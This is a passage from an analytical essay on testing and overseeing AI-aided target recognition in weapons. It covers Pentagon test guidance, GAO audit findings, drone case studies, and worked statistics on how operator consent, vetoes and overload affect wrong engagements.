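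Under the manual, operational testing "may include" tests of the AI model on its own, but testing of the integrated system "must include" an evaluation of how the model interacts with the human-machine team. Testers also have to measure how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it performs unintended ones, how quickly it responds and how much work it can handle. The manual counts the human as part of the system here, so a gunner's firing at a bus because of a false cue would plausibly count as an unintended task.

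This is close to the third position, but a programme could report a total number of wrong engagements without separating the recogniser's mistakes from the gunner's. That total would show how safe the pair was in the test, but it would be a poor guide to their safety after a software update, because nobody could tell which part of the result had changed.

The manual also requires an independent set of test data that testers don't share with the developers. This data has to include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data, and should grow over time. A programme could use the same scenes to test the gunners. The office of the director of operational test and evaluation can approve exceptions to the procedures for programmes it oversees.

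The Department of Defense's guidebook for earlier, developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also describes tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust" as critical for avoiding costly rework. Calibrated trust means operators rely on a system about as much as its performance justifies. Slides on the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, warn that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, and that evaluators will have to characterise risks beyond the conditions they have tested. For an aided sight, this would mean extrapolating the gunner's acceptance rate to conditions that no gunner has tried, which is harder to justify than extrapolating a measurement of a physical component.

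The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that the Pentagon's models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature". A requirement to evaluate the human-machine team will be weak if testers choose weak measures.

### What auditors and Army trials have found

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined how ten parts of the US military and its defence agencies apply the Pentagon's Responsible AI policy in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Each part answered for one project, and the uses examined included automatic target recognition. Officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, so the ten projects are a small sample, and GAO cautions against generalising from them.

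According to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), an article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, one project would give the Army's planned XM30 infantry fighting vehicle sensors that find and track enemy drones, so that soldiers can react faster. Another puts automatic target recognition on the Navy's uncrewed vessels. The word "automatic" doesn't show whether a person would approve each engagement.

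EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that six of the ten survey respondents said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not. Seven expected someone to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, while three didn't know. Four said that no requirements for their project matched the Responsible AI tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring.

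For aided recognition, the uncertainty about monitoring matters most, because an army can't learn how often gunners accept false cues in service unless somebody records the cues and decisions. But the survey ran from June to August 2025, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that some of the projects were at an early stage. An official who didn't yet know the monitoring plan may have been asked too soon. Czyz also said that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. GAO surveyed officials and did not test the systems, so its results are evidence about oversight, not about how well operators check a recogniser.

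Two other problems could make it harder for the Pentagon to run good joint tests. In a response quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Air Force complained that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or model characteristics. Testers who don't know what a recogniser was trained on will struggle to choose objects that are new to it. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division is also short of staff. According to GAO, its job includes building trust through rigorous testing and monitoring, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Military Times reports that officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The military services run most of their own tests, so this shortage doesn't prevent joint testing, but it leaves fewer specialists to help programmes design it.

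The Army's recent work on aided recognition for drones comes closest to testing the operator and recogniser together in the field. ExecutiveGov reports that the C5ISR Center adapted its software with an operational unit and refined it using soldiers' feedback, but gives no performance figures for the soldiers or the software. As in the early ATLAS trials, soldiers' feedback cannot replace a measured acceptance rate.

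Before the live flight test at Yuma, the Center is combining the recogniser with software that coordinates groups of drones, which makes the operator's workload a central question. An operator who receives two cues a minute from one drone has up to 30 seconds for each, but only five seconds with six such drones. If the Army planted false cues in both set-ups and recorded every decision, it could measure how much worse operators are at rejecting them with six drones than with one.

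## Whether systems approved as aids stay aids

An acceptance rate from a joint test holds only for the way operators used the weapon in that test. If an army later gives them a smaller part in the decision, the rate no longer predicts how often wrong engagements will occur, even if nobody has changed the recogniser's code. The operators' part can shrink when a unit turns on an automatic mode that only a rule had kept off, when one approval comes to cover many objects, or when one operator has to supervise more weapons.

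### When only a setting prevents automatic engagement

The American company Anduril makes the Altius family of small drones, which launch from a tube and can carry a warhead. According to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), users can program them before take-off to find and strike a target without a remote pilot. Palmer Luckey, the company's founder, said the drone has "a brain on it" that can look for targets, identify them and fly into them. A drone that does this fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

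The operator has a larger role in accounts of how people use Altius. Trae Stephens, another founder of Anduril, agreed in Intelligencer's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023) that a person decides what to strike. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Anduril Demonstrates Lattice for Mission Autonomy at US Army EDGE23 Exercise* (2023) describes how software sent two of the drones to search for an air-defence site, and how a soldier designated the site as hostile before authorising the strike. Tan notes that Anduril has marketed Altius as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene, but that in practice the operator reportedly has to approve each engagement.

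Luckey is describing a product his company sells, and people working closely with Ukraine's military told Michigan Public that many new weapons, from a range of companies, had not performed as advertised. But if Altius can do what he says, whether it is still an aid depends on what stops it from striking without approval, and none of these accounts covers that.

The possible barriers to a strike without human approval differ greatly in strength. If Anduril never wrote the code for such a strike, an army would need a new version of the software, which would give testers a reason to examine it again. If the code exists but a menu setting turns it off, a unit under pressure could turn it on in seconds, and no new version would prompt a test. If only the manual forbids such a strike, the software may already allow it without any change of setting.

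Customers also don't have to use a weapon as its manufacturer intended. The Turkish company STM says that a human operator fully performs the precision strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. In 2021 a United Nations report described forces in Libya using Kargu-2s, without a data link between operator and munition, against convoys and retreating fighters. According to Tan, some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

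Outsiders would struggle to notice if the American military stopped using a system only as an aid. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies Directive 3000.09 to specific weapons. The White House has ordered a yearly review, but it covers the directive itself, so it may not reveal that a unit has begun to use an old weapon in a new way.

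### From one target to a group, an area or a lost link

An operator's approval can also extend to decisions the operator never saw. This may matter little, as with early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Tan explains that operators mostly piloted it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, and that its guidance could keep pursuing the selected target if the link failed. Even then, the operator had chosen that particular target seconds earlier.

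The drones Ukraine used against Russian airbases in June 2025 are harder to classify. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled them into Russia in trucks and launched 117 of them. According to an SBU statement in Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), some lost their signal and continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence, and their warheads detonated on contact with a "specifically designated target".

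That statement could describe two different weapons. Tan describes drones that, after losing the link, could use their own vision to identify and prioritise targets within groups operators had selected. But Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says the ability to continue came from ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that hobbyists use. An autopilot can follow a route to a parked bomber without recognising anything.

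CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* suggests planners probably trained vision software on museum aircraft to help pilots hit weak points, but finds "no public confirmation" of autonomous strikes that used it. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider's Web Still Needs Humans* likewise finds no direct evidence that such software guided the final approach. Winberg's *We have the technology* argues that the SBU's videos show pilots steering drones that had flown planned routes. The operation offers little evidence that a recogniser chose the targets, though it is good evidence that a strike can continue after the operator loses contact.

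It was also an easy case for an early decision, because a bomber parked on a remote airbase looks like little else nearby and will usually still be there ten minutes later. Tanks are harder because they move, which exposes a weakness in the Pentagon's phrase "specific target group". The directive's examples are a "particular" flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. Tan describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered to seek cover by the time the swarm arrives, Tan asks, may it hunt for them one by one?

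The answer should depend on whether anyone still knows which tanks they are:

| Situation when the swarm arrives | What the recogniser must settle | Is it still a specific target group? |
|---|---|---|
| The tanks are together where the operator saw them | Which tank to hit | Yes, this is close to the directive's own example |
| They have scattered, but a reconnaissance drone has tracked each one | Which tracked tank to hit | Probably |
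| They have scattered and nobody has tracked them | Whether each object is a tank, and one of those tanks | Doubtful |
| The swarm attacks any tank in the area | Whether each object is a tank | No, on the most natural reading |

Without tracking, the recogniser can't tell a tank in the original formation from another of the same model. The operator's selection therefore becomes a description that the swarm applies to whatever it finds. Tan thinks this arguably breaks the chain of human judgment, even if the swarm stays inside the area the commander assigned. It is also unclear whether a commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful strike on something else.

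The delay has a measurable cost as well. If tanks can drive in any direction at speed $v$ for time $t$, they could be anywhere within an area of

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

After 20 minutes at 20 kilometres per hour, the ten tanks could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres. Suppose the recogniser finds nine of them and raises one false alarm per ten square kilometres. If the tanks were still in the square kilometre where they started, it would need to search only that square and would raise 0.1 false alarms on average. Over the whole area it would raise about 14, so most of the objects it marked would not be tanks. Roads and hills would shrink the area, which grows with the square of the delay, but even a five-minute delay would raise the expected false alarms from 0.1 to almost one.

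A programme could define the directive's phrase numerically by limiting how old an approval may be and how far from the original position a weapon may search. These limits would be easy to test, but also easy to relax unless the army treats them as part of the evidence on which it approved the weapon.

### When one operator supervises more weapons

Companies sell autonomy partly as a way to need fewer operators. Breaking Defense's *Anduril’s new tech could allow single operator to control ‘hundreds’* quotes Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, complaining that unmanned formations have "way too many people inside".

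Some of this saving is harmless. The War Zone's *Inside Anduril's Bolt-M Kamikaze Drone Program* describes an interface that leaves the operator four decisions: where to look, what to follow, how to engage and when to strike. Software that takes over the flying lets one person handle more drones, but it doesn't shorten the time that person needs to tell a tank from a tractor.

Suppose that each drone produces a cue every ten minutes and that an operator needs 30 seconds to check one. The operator can keep up with 20 drones. With 40, the operator can check only half of the cues in time. The rest lapse if the weapon requires the operator's consent to strike, but lead to strikes if the operator has only a veto.

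The following figures are per 1,000 objects the drones examine, using the earlier example of 9 true and 50 false cues. The operator accepts 95% of the true cues and 2% of the false ones he or she has time to check.

| Drones per operator | Targets engaged with consent | Wrong engagements with consent | Targets engaged with a veto | Wrong engagements with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
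| 25 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 8.6 | 11 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 0.5 | 8.8 | 26 |

An overloaded operator therefore causes missed targets under a consent rule and wrong strikes under a veto rule. The operator is equally careful in both cases, so a good acceptance rate from a joint test would not reveal the difference. A commander with 40 drones per operator would be tempted to change from consent to a veto, because this could double the number of targets engaged, and the benefit would be visible well before anyone had counted the wrong strikes.

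In its doctrine, the American military now envisages something like this change. In April 2026 it approved new guidance on joint targeting, the process its forces use to decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished document, and its story, carried by NDTV, quotes a chapter on the future that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts these with current systems, in which a human initiates actions. It also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

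The quoted passages don't establish that AI may fire without approval. Targeting includes many actions short of a strike, such as sending a drone back for a second look, and the passages don't specify which ones AI would start. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't supply them. However, the word "monitoring" suggests that a person can veto an action rather than having to approve it, and a person who monitors hundreds of weapons may veto few of their actions.

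Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official repeated the assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and added that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This describes current practice, so it is compatible with the doctrine's chapter about the future and does not guarantee that a weapon fielded this year as an aid will still be one in 2030. The statement can also be accurate only if it excludes older automation, such as Patriot's automatic mode.

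### The case for automatic use

Supporters of automatic use would reply that keeping every weapon an aid also has drawbacks. An operator can approve a drone's strike only over a working link, and in Ukraine, Russian jamming has often blocked the signal and made remotely piloted drones useless. Luckey argued to Michigan Public that drones that need no guidance after launch are very hard to detect and stop. On this view, if an army insists on an operator's consent, the enemy can disable its weapons by jamming the link.

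The argument is strong, but it also suggests that automatic use would not be a rare fallback. If a weapon may select targets whenever it loses its link, the enemy's jamming determines how often a person checks the recogniser. An army that expects heavy jamming should therefore expect automatic use to be normal, and needs proof that the recogniser is good enough for it. A narrower rule would let the weapon continue only against the object the operator had already chosen. This would allow many of the strikes that jamming now prevents, without relying on the recogniser to find a new target.

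Speed is another reason. The targeting doctrine raises the concern that an opponent whose machines don't wait for approval will act first, and Tan cites the V2U, a Russian munition that can reportedly select and engage targets on its own, as a possible example. The concern is most convincing for defence against missiles and drones, where seconds count, and much less convincing for a strike on a supply depot. A programme that cites speed ought to show how much time the operator's decision takes.

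Operators are also scarce. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) lists lower reliance on human operators among the reasons Russia and Ukraine want AI drones. Anduril makes the same case for the United States and its allies because older unmanned systems take a lot of people to run, according to Defense Advancement's *Anduril Launches Software to Manage Teams of Autonomous Systems*. Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, denies that this means "taking humans out of the loop" and says it makes human decision-makers more effective and more accountable. A commander who picks the area, the time and the kind of target does make a decision but, like the crew of a fire-and-forget missile, makes it too early to catch the recogniser's errors.

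Finally, supporters count on commanders to refuse weapons that don't work. A drone that attacks a tractor instead of a tank is wasted, and one that attacks friendly troops harms its own side, so commanders have good reason to leave an unreliable automatic mode off. But they also want weapons that reach their targets. The researcher Kateryna Bondar reports in Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) that AI-enabled drones often need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine.

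That is an impressive gain, but it measures how many drones it takes to achieve an objective, not how often software picks the wrong object. The commander's self-interest is also a limited safeguard, because it protects best against errors the commander will hear about, such as a strike on friendly troops or a tank that survives and shoots back. If a drone destroys a farmer's truck ten kilometres behind enemy lines, the commander may learn only that it hit a vehicle.

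### Why records from aided use do not certify automatic use

After two years with an aid, an army will have a long record of successful strikes, and someone will cite it as proof that the recogniser can act alone. The Pentagon's current plans make this likely. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth has set up Project Agincourt to prepare a command for autonomous warfare, due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The National Law Review reports that the Army has also ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, the project's leaders promise that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems the military buys in quantity, and that systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

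Judging weapons by performance is sensible, but combat performance under an operator's control is the performance of a pair. Take 100 patrols like the one in the thousand-object example. The recogniser marks 900 of 1,000 targets and 4,950 of 99,000 non-targets, so about 15% of its cues are right. An analyst who sees only the operators' decisions would get a different impression, which would depend on how well they checked:

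| False cues that operators accept | Cues that operators approve | Strikes that hit real targets | Cues that are actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 90% | 15% |
| 20% | 32% | 46% | 15% |
| 50% | 57% | 26% | 15% |

With careful operators, nine strikes in ten hit a real target, but this is because of the operators. Careless operators produce visibly bad results only if someone finds out what the strikes hit. Otherwise the army sees only that operators approved 57% of cues, and can't see that this is nearly four times the share that was right.

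The approval rate is a dangerous basis for deciding whether the army still needs operators. If they approve almost everything, the recogniser may be excellent or nobody may be checking it, and these two cases call for opposite decisions.

Missed targets also distort the record. In this example the recogniser never marked 100 of the targets, so they don't appear in the log of cues. If the crew found some of them by eye, the army knows that the recogniser missed at least that many. Finding the rest by checking random unmarked objects would take a lot of work, because only about one in 940 would be a target. The army would have to check about 9,400 objects to find ten.

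Rejected cues should be the most useful part of the log, because in automatic use the system would have struck each of those objects. But armies seldom find out what the objects were. Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. If doctors confirm a diagnosis only in patients who tested positive, the test's measured accuracy will be wrong. In the example, careful operators reject 4,896 cues, of which 45 are real targets. Checking a random sample of 500 rejected cues would show fairly well how often the operators were right, with about a tenth of the work of checking them all.

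Operators also influence which scenes enter the record. They may switch the aid off in snow or in a crowded town, where they have learned it performs badly. Switching it off makes the weapon safer while the system is an aid, but leaves the army with hardly any data on the conditions where automatic use would be most dangerous.

Aided use therefore provides better evidence that a recogniser is unfit to act alone than that it is fit. If operators rejected thousands of cues and a check of a sample confirms that they were right, the recogniser isn't ready to act alone at that threshold. If they rejected few, the army has learned little until it checks the cues they accepted.

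### Evidence that would transfer

Some records from aided use remain valuable because they show how often the sensor breaks down and how well the software performs on new terrain. If the army saved the score of every cue, it can also work out what an automatic mode with a higher threshold would have marked, since every object above that threshold was also above the lower one and is already in the log. The army would need to check what the object actually was only for these high-scoring cues, including the ones that operators rejected.

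A silent trial can fill most of the remaining gaps. The recogniser runs on a vehicle or drone during exercises or patrols and records every object it would have attacked, but it shows the crew nothing and controls no weapon. The crew therefore can't filter its output or switch it off in bad weather. Because the crew works without help, the trial also gives the unaided result that a joint test needs.

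The trial's results can only be as accurate as its ground truth, the record of what each object really was. That record must be independent of both the recogniser's images and the crew's opinions. On a range, testers can put satellite trackers on every vehicle, tanks and tractors alike. They then know where all the targets are and can count the misses that nobody noticed. On a real patrol, they would need a ground survey or pictures taken at about the same time by a different kind of sensor.

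The trial must still cover the roughly 3,000 independent non-targets calculated earlier, and a drone that circles one tractor for an hour has covered only one. Testers can then reuse the recordings for later versions of the software. Schimpf told Michigan Public that, by Ukrainian estimates, a given drone has a life span of about four weeks. An army that updates its software at that pace can't hold a new field trial for every update.

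A silent recogniser never attacks anything, so it leaves two questions open. The first is how often a missile in automatic use would switch targets as it gets closer and its view changes. Its aim may jump from a tank to the truck beside it, and testers would have to fly the weapon with an inert warhead to measure how often this happens. The second is how well the recogniser handles decoys, because the enemy will adapt to automatic use. A painted sheet that software takes for a tank is of little use against a gunner who can see that it is a sheet, but it becomes worth making once nobody looks before the weapon strikes. The trial therefore has to include decoys built specifically to fool this recogniser, even if no crew using it as an aid has ever reported one.
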